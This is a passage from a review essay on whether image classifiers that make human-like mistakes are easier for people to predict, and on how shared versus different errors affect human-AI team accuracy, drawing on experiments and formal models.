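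After each prediction, participants learned what the classifier had answered. This feedback helped a little at first, but not reliably. Those who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 over the three blocks, always below the score they could have got by predicting that the classifier would be right every time. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people did not improve over several rounds.

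The other participants had extra help in the second and third blocks, where they saw the four pictures closest to each test picture in a simplified map of the classifier's representations. They averaged 13.9 and then 14.3, significantly better than participants without this help. Only the second average was above the 14 they would have scored by always predicting that the classifier would be right. They did best when the neighbouring pictures belonged to the category the classifier had chosen, and were misled when few of them did.

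Seeing the neighbours also lowered participants' own accuracy at recognising baseball, from 98.9% to about 93%. For one picture, accuracy was only 56%, compared with 99% among people who saw it without neighbours. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that these participants had begun to see a little as the machine did. If so, a person and a classifier can become more alike because the person changes, which is not obviously an improvement.

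The experiment also shows that self-ratings can be misleading. Participants without the extra pictures made worse predictions than those with them, but were slightly more confident.

Research on other kinds of AI is similarly mixed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people overestimate how closely the choices of the language model GPT-4o match human ones, which supports the idea of projection. But in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people tended to overestimate AI systems relative to themselves. They also expected a system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People seem to predict an AI's answers from both their own answers and a general belief about how capable machines are, and a classifier with human-like mistakes fits their own answers but not that belief.

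### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether people could identify a classifier's wrong answer, but not whether they could predict that it would fail. They showed online workers an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and told them that an algorithm had misidentified it. The workers had to pick the algorithm's answer from five labels, four of them chosen at random from ImageNet's other classes. Some workers also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced the classifier most.

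The researchers sorted the mistakes by eye according to their likely cause. The table gives the share of correct guesses in the more carefully controlled of their two experiments:

| Likely cause of the mistake | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The official label is wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| The classifier named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
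| The background suggests something else | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The classifier relied on only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| All mistakes | 200 | 73% | 63% |

The first column of scores is some of the best evidence for the second step of the argument. People were much better at guessing mistakes they might make themselves, based on an object's general appearance, than mistakes based on the background or a single part. In one of the harder cases, the classifier labelled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", although there was no curtain in it. However, the test makes look-alike mistakes a little too easy to guess. If the picture shows a wolf, "husky" stands out from four random labels such as "teapot", whereas a real user has no list to choose from.

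The saliency maps made people worse at guessing, and the first experiment gave a similar result (73% with maps and 81% without). The harm was greatest for look-alikes and backgrounds. Shen and Huang do not know why. The maps may have confused workers, who each saw five at once, or they may describe a classifier poorly when it fails. Either way, showing people what a classifier relied on is not a dependable substitute for mistakes that make sense to them.

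Mistakes on adversarial images should be the hardest to predict, since no person would normally make them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports eight experiments in which 1,800 participants guessed the labels that networks had given to such images. One set contained abstract patterns that AlexNet had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, they picked the network's 74% of the time. They also did better than chance with photographs altered only in one corner (73%) and with objects whose surface had been designed to mislead a network from any angle (60%).

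Zhou and Firestone explain this by the difference between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier has to choose a label and cannot make this distinction, so a person can sometimes predict its mistake by asking what the image resembles most. If that is right, people can predict some classifier mistakes that they would never make themselves.

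In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that people's ability to predict a network's labels for adversarial images is much weaker than it first appears. They reanalysed the experiments in which Zhou and Firestone had people choose from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone had reported that about nine in ten participants did better than chance, but chance was only one image in 48. On average, participants chose the network's label for 10% of the images, and none of the 335 chose it for as many as half.

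Dujmović and colleagues then chose ten of the images and offered four labels for each. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 50% of the time. When the alternatives also suited the image, that fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People could tell roughly what kind of thing the network would name, but not which specific label it would give. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", but "lighter" and "table lamp" fit it about as well.

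The reanalysis also contains good evidence that people predict a machine's answers by consulting their own perception. In one version of the 48-label test, Zhou and Firestone told participants to think like a machine, and in another they simply asked, "What is this?" Agreement with the network was 10.1% in the first and 10.0% in the second, so trying to think like a machine apparently made no difference. Trust in the network's accuracy cannot explain this result, because the images had no correct label.

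### How bad a mistake seems

People may think less badly of a classifier when they find its mistakes understandable, whether or not they predicted them. For *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed 15 machine-learning students and engineers who had just used three image classifiers, with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. At least five said they preferred wrong answers that were plausible to a person. Mistaking a cat for a dog seemed less serious to them than mistaking it for an aeroplane. The paper leaves open whether a classifier with more plausible mistakes is preferable.

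Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, measured the effect of obvious mistakes, though with text instead of images. Participants saw 30 sentences that shoppers had written about either a jacket or a laptop, each with a label. Ten were easy to classify ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), ten were difficult, and ten could have been about either product. Three imaginary classifiers each got eight sentences wrong, which made them all 73% accurate. Participants judged them very differently:

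| Where the mistakes were | Judged accuracy | Labels participants accepted on those ten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 21% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 58% |
| Sentences that fit either product | 78% | 67% |

The last column suggests that people missed the less obvious mistakes rather than forgave them. Only two of the ten labels were right in each case. Participants noticed almost every error on the easy sentences but accepted most of the wrong labels on the ambiguous ones. Several said they agreed with the label when in doubt. A classifier with human-like mistakes may therefore seem more accurate than it is, because its users are unsure of the right answer in the cases it gets wrong. Participants did not know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the effect may not be specific to machines.

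The kind of mistake mattered less when people had to spend money. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one to 21 cents after five. But the average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, which was not a significant difference.

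One reason may be that both patterns were easy to spot, since participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between a tool that behaves as people expect and one whose abilities are clear to them. A tool can meet people's expectations by resembling a person, but neither quality requires the resemblance. People rely on calculators, which are nothing like people, because they know what calculators can do. A classifier that failed on every photograph taken at night and no others would be easy to predict, however strange its mistakes were. The anti-human-like decision aids also followed a rule, but users would have had to work out that the aid failed on the cases they found easiest.

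### Whether people can interpret more capable models

If people understood what a network responds to, they might be able to predict its behaviour without sharing its mistakes. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could understand six vision transformers in this way. A sparse autoencoder split each network's representation into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one kind of thing, such as a wheel. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted, and an artificial image designed to activate it, then clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new photograph. Clicks were scored on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Other participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

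| Network | Trained on | Typical click score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

The four newer networks classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than the two trained on labels, but people understood their features less well than those of ViT-B, which is about the same size. Across the six networks, neither accuracy on ImageNet nor performance on two other visual tasks correlated significantly with the click score. Greater capability evidently does not make a network easier to understand. It may or may not make a network harder to understand, since six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

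People's confidence was again misleading, because they felt surest about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them. This is another reason to be careful with the predictability ratings that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues collected.

Networks whose odd-one-out choices on the THINGS objects were closer to people's were more interpretable, as measured by click scores (correlation 0.84). This correlation for broad similarity is only just significant, and a second set of human judgements gave a weaker one (0.71) that was not significant. Agreement with people on finer distinctions made no significant difference, and neither did relying on the same parts of a photograph as people do. The concentration of a feature's responses was a better predictor of interpretability. People found it easier to understand a feature that responded to one small area than one that responded weakly across the whole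 picture.

Colin and colleagues suggest that training on odd-one-out judgements might make networks more interpretable. AligNet trains networks this way, but their study did not include it. Their participants also did not predict any labels, and someone who can locate a network's wheel feature may still not know when the network will mistake a tractor for a lorry.

### Human-aligned classifiers and real users

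There appears to be no published experiment in which people tried to predict the behaviour of a classifier trained to resemble them. The nearest evidence comes from studies of artificial decision aids and of ordinary classifiers. The decision aids made human-like mistakes, but users only rated how predictable the aids were. Users did make predictions about the ordinary classifiers, but those studies included no more human-like classifier for comparison.

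The missing experiment would not be difficult, because harmonized networks, AligNet networks and networks trained on the developmental diet all have ordinary counterparts with the same architecture. Participants could predict the answers of one version or the other on the same photographs, without a list of wrong labels to choose from. People predict correct answers much more easily than mistakes, so the two versions would need to be equally accurate on those photographs. Otherwise, participants would find the more accurate version easier to predict. Researchers would also have to score predictions separately for the network's correct answers and its mistakes, because a network could become more predictable overall while its users remained just as bad at noticing when it was about to be wrong.

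## Human-like mistakes when a person and a classifier decide together

Users may find a classifier's mistake easy to foresee but hard to correct. If the classifier fails on the same pictures as its user, neither can catch the other's errors. Many designers of decision aids therefore aim for complementarity, in which a person and a machine together decide more accurately than either would alone. This requires the two to make different mistakes, so making a classifier's mistakes more human-like makes complementarity harder to achieve.

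### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose a person and a classifier are each right on 80% of images. How much they can gain from working together depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

| Their mistakes | Error consistency | At least one is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same images | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 96% | 64% |
| Never on the same images | −0.25 | 100% | 60% |

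The third column shows the best case, in which the pair settles on the right answer whenever only one of them has it. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 20% of 20% of the images, or 4%, so the pair is right on 96%. The last column shows the worst case, in which the pair always settles on the wrong answer when they differ. Human-like mistakes therefore lower the best possible result and raise the worst.

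Between these extremes, the result depends on how well the pair resolves its disagreements. Let $D$ be the share of images on which exactly one of them is right, and $q$ the share of those on which the pair chooses the right answer. The pair's accuracy is then

$$0.8 + D\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Tossing a coin to choose between the two answers gives 80% accuracy however much the mistakes overlap. If the pair chooses correctly in 70% of the cases where only one of them is right, its accuracy rises to 86.4% when the mistakes are unrelated ($D$ = 32%) and 88% when they are never shared ($D$ = 40%). If it chooses correctly in only 40% of those cases, its accuracy falls to about 77% when the mistakes are unrelated and 76% when they are never shared.

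Blurring OpenCLIP's input made its mistakes more like people's. If the whole benchmark is treated as a single test, the same arithmetic shows that at least one of the two, person or model, was right on about 89% of the images without the blur and about 85% with it. Roughly half of the drop comes from the model's lower accuracy and half from the greater overlap between its mistakes and people's.

These limits apply only to pairs that choose between their two initial answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and a machine that exchange information may settle on a label neither initially proposed.

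### Building a team from different mistakes

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people classify noisy photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined each person's answer with the output of one of five convolutional networks. It estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people and networks, compared with about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. (These correlations describe the observers' underlying support for each label, so they are not error consistencies.)

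Confidence helped the model weigh the two labels against each other. On the noisiest photographs, combining the labels alone was 63.6% accurate. Adding both observers' confidence and a correction for the labels each tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%. However, a mixed pair did better than two people or two networks only if the person and the network were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment", and they note that this conflicts with the aim of imitating human vision.

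In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023; conference version 2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues tried a much simpler way of combining answers. They used small CIFAR-10 photographs that three online workers had each labelled with about 82% accuracy. They trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 photographs with the workers' labels and tested them on another 10,000. All 13 were more accurate than the individual workers, but they tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when trained on different workers' labels.

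The table shows the results when Liu and colleagues paired a partner with one of the classifiers, which was 85.0% accurate alone. In the ideal case, the team is right whenever either member is. In the realistic case, the team uses the partner's answer whenever the classifier's confidence is 0.6 or less.

| Partner | Ideal team | Realistic team |
|---|---|---|
| One person (81.9% accurate) | 95.8% | 90.1% |
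| Majority of three people (91.0% accurate) | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| The most helpful second classifier | 92.3% | 87.3% |

The person was a better partner than any of the classifiers, despite being less accurate than all of them, because the person's mistakes overlapped less with the paired classifier's. The ideal scores imply an error consistency of about 0.1 between the paired classifier and the person, but 0.56 between the paired classifier and a 90% accurate one that Liu and colleagues give as an example.

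Some of the workers' unusual mistakes were probably careless. A majority vote of three workers removed half of the errors, so many were not mistakes that people generally make. The experiment therefore shows that a second observer who makes different mistakes is useful, but it is weaker evidence that people and machines perceive the pictures differently. Liu and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold by comparing results, apparently on the test photographs, so the realistic scores may be slightly too high. A fixed rule made every decision, so nobody in the experiment received advice.

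Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, looked for how much two observers' errors can overlap before pairing them stops helping. They measured overlap as the correlation between the observers' errors, which equals error consistency when the two are equally accurate. They tested 4,000 pairings of a person with a network on Steyvers and colleagues' images, where the threshold correlation was about 0.2 for 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

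The pattern is more trustworthy than the theory behind it. Guo and colleagues' formula is exact only for observers who are close to guessing. For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a correlation threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Their explanation of the formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for the same observers.

### Agreement and complementarity in a single model

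In practice, a classifier usually gives advice and a person decides whether to follow it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, studied what happens if a user's trust depends on how often the classifier agrees with them. They assume that users keep their own answer whenever they feel confident. When unsure, users follow the advice with probability $r$, the share of the confident cases on which the classifier agreed with them. If the classifier's accuracy on the uncertain images is $a_m$ and the user's is $a_h$, the final accuracy on those images is

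$$r\,a_m + (1 - r)\,a_h$$

Suppose a user is right on 60% of the images they are unsure about, and follows a classifier's advice on those images as often as it agrees with them on the images they are confident about. If the classifier is right on 90% of the first group and agrees with the user on 70% of the second, the user's accuracy on the first group rises to 81%. With a classifier that is right on 85% and agrees on 95%, it rises to 84%, because the user follows the less accurate classifier more often.

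A designer therefore wants a model to minimise both $L_a$, its disagreement with the user on confident images, and $L_c$, its errors on uncertain ones. The theorem concerns the exchange rate between them. If training nudges the model's weights in the direction that improves agreement fastest, $L_c$ rises by

$$\mathcal{T} = -\frac{\nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_a}{\lVert \nabla L_a \rVert^2} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_r}{2\alpha - 1}\,\frac{d_c}{d_a}\,(-\cos\phi)$$

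for each unit by which $L_a$ falls. Here $d_a$ and $d_c$ are the distances of the model's weights from the best settings for agreement and for complementarity, and $\alpha$ is the user's accuracy when confident. $\lambda_r$ compares how sharply the two losses curve, and $\phi$ is the angle between their gradients. When the two aims pull in opposing directions, $\cos\phi$ is negative and the right-hand side is positive. As the model approaches the best setting for agreement, $d_a$ shrinks towards zero and the price of further agreement grows without limit. The price is also higher when confident users are often wrong.

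The theorem shows that one model cannot be optimal for both tasks if their best settings differ, but it does not rule out a good compromise. Near any smooth optimum, further gains on one task become tiny, which is why the loss on the other looks infinite relative to them. By the same reasoning, a model at the best setting for agreement could give up a little agreement for a relatively large gain in accuracy on the uncertain images.

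The proof is also limited to simple models trained with logistic loss, a standard penalty, and does not cover deep networks in general. The factor $2\alpha - 1$ comes from a step that assumes that there are only two possible labels and that the user's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model made human-like mistakes, the second assumption would fail.

Amin, Yin and Khanna propose training two specialist models, one to agree with users where they are confident and one to be accurate where they are not. For each image, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. They tested this on ten ImageNet classes, five of everyday objects and five of dog breeds. They simulated the users, who were 65.1% accurate without help:

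| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the user with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching helped users most, but the switching system was 7.5 points more accurate alone than with a user (bottom row), so the pair did not achieve complementarity. The single models trained to complement the user or to improve the team's accuracy did achieve it.

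The comparison also favours switching. The researchers stopped training early, at about human accuracy, so that users could still contribute, and the switching system has the weights of two networks. Because it labels images without any information about the individual user, it is itself a single, larger classifier. The result therefore seems to show a limit on what one small model can learn, more than a basic conflict between agreement and complementarity. The simulated users followed the trust rule that the method assumes, so the experiment cannot test whether real users follow it.

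### Users who overlook the overlap

Shared mistakes can also mislead users when the classifier agrees with them. In the opening example, suppose there are only two possible labels. If the mistakes are unrelated, the person and the classifier agree on 68% of images and are both right on 64%, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their mistakes always coincide, an agreed answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as the person alone. A user who treats the classifier as an independent second opinion will then be too confident.

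Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analysed this error, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate a number from pieces of evidence, and the person combines the two estimates as though they shared none. If $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, the person's expected squared error is

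$$\frac{T + 2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

where $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ measure how informative the person's background knowledge, the person's own evidence and the AI's evidence are, and $T$ is the sum of the three. Take values of 1, 1 and 0.5. Alone, the person has an expected error of 0.50. Help from an AI that shares 20% of its evidence with the person reduces this to 0.43, but help from one that shares 80% raises it to 0.53. The second AI does provide some new information, but the person loses more by counting the old evidence twice.

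When the overlap is below 50%, a person does better with an AI of any quality than alone. Above 50%, a weak AI makes the person do worse, and above a second limit (75% in this example) the assisted person never does better than the better of the two would alone. At any overlap above zero, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with the person, because the person keeps misusing its advice. Someone who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it. These are theoretical results about numerical estimates, but they suggest that when a classifier is trained to use the same parts of a picture as people do, its agreement may feel like confirmation even though it adds little.

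Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, proved that users who don't know how good a machine is can still be sure of gaining from it if its errors are negatively correlated with their own and they know a minimum for how closely its answers are related to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better machine or a less reliable user. Byun and Wilder also compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and found that the errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Prompting the models for contrarian reasoning lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the drop from 0.22 to −0.34 was the only case in 12 attempts where a positive correlation became negative. Forecasters often work from the same public information,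 so the correlations for images could be quite different.

### Whether users would accept the better advice

Defenders of human-like mistakes can reply that a complementary classifier helps only if people listen to it, and that they will stop listening once it makes a mistake no person would make. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that people were less likely to take advice that contradicted their own answer when it came from an aid whose mistakes differed from theirs. Such aids still improved accuracy slightly more than human-like ones, but fell further short of their potential. More broadly, Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

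But users can reject bad advice only if they notice it is bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with AI advisers. Unless participants learned the correct answers, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in interactive conversations where the participant was already confident of the truth.

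If the same holds for pictures, absurd mistakes do less direct damage than human-like ones. Users are confident about easy pictures, so they can overrule a classifier that makes an absurd mistake on one. Human-like mistakes occur on difficult pictures, where users have little basis for objecting. An absurd mistake does its damage later, if it makes users ignore good advice on a picture they find hard. The reply therefore reduces the advantage of complementary mistakes, but the available evidence does not show that it eliminates that advantage.

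A classifier could also make mistakes that seem plausible to the user but that the user would not make. If it calls a wolf a husky in a photograph that the user recognises correctly, the user can understand the mistake and correct it. Training on soft labels or similarity judgements might make such mistakes more likely, but none of these experiments tested a classifier of this kind as an adviser.

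### Where each property matters more

Differences between the classifier's mistakes and the person's are most valuable when the person examines every picture and has some way to tell which answer to trust, such as a reliable confidence score. Liu and colleagues suggest detecting cancer in medical images as one such use. A second reader who misses the same tumours as the first adds little, even if the misses are understandable. If users cannot choose between conflicting answers better than chance, these differences bring no benefit, and designers would do better to improve the classifier's accuracy or its confidence scores.

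When a classifier works alone, as in sorting a large photo collection, sharing a person's mistakes does not affect the result, because no person is also deciding. Predictable mistakes are more useful than human-like ones, since they help the owner choose which pictures to give the classifier. A classifier does need to share people's mistakes when it is used to predict them, for instance which road signs drivers will misread in fog.

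Liu and colleagues also suggest pairing a human-like classifier with an ordinary one. Its mistakes would differ from the ordinary classifier's, as a person's do, so the automatic pair might gain some of the accuracy that now requires a human partner, even if the human-like classifier were less accurate alone.
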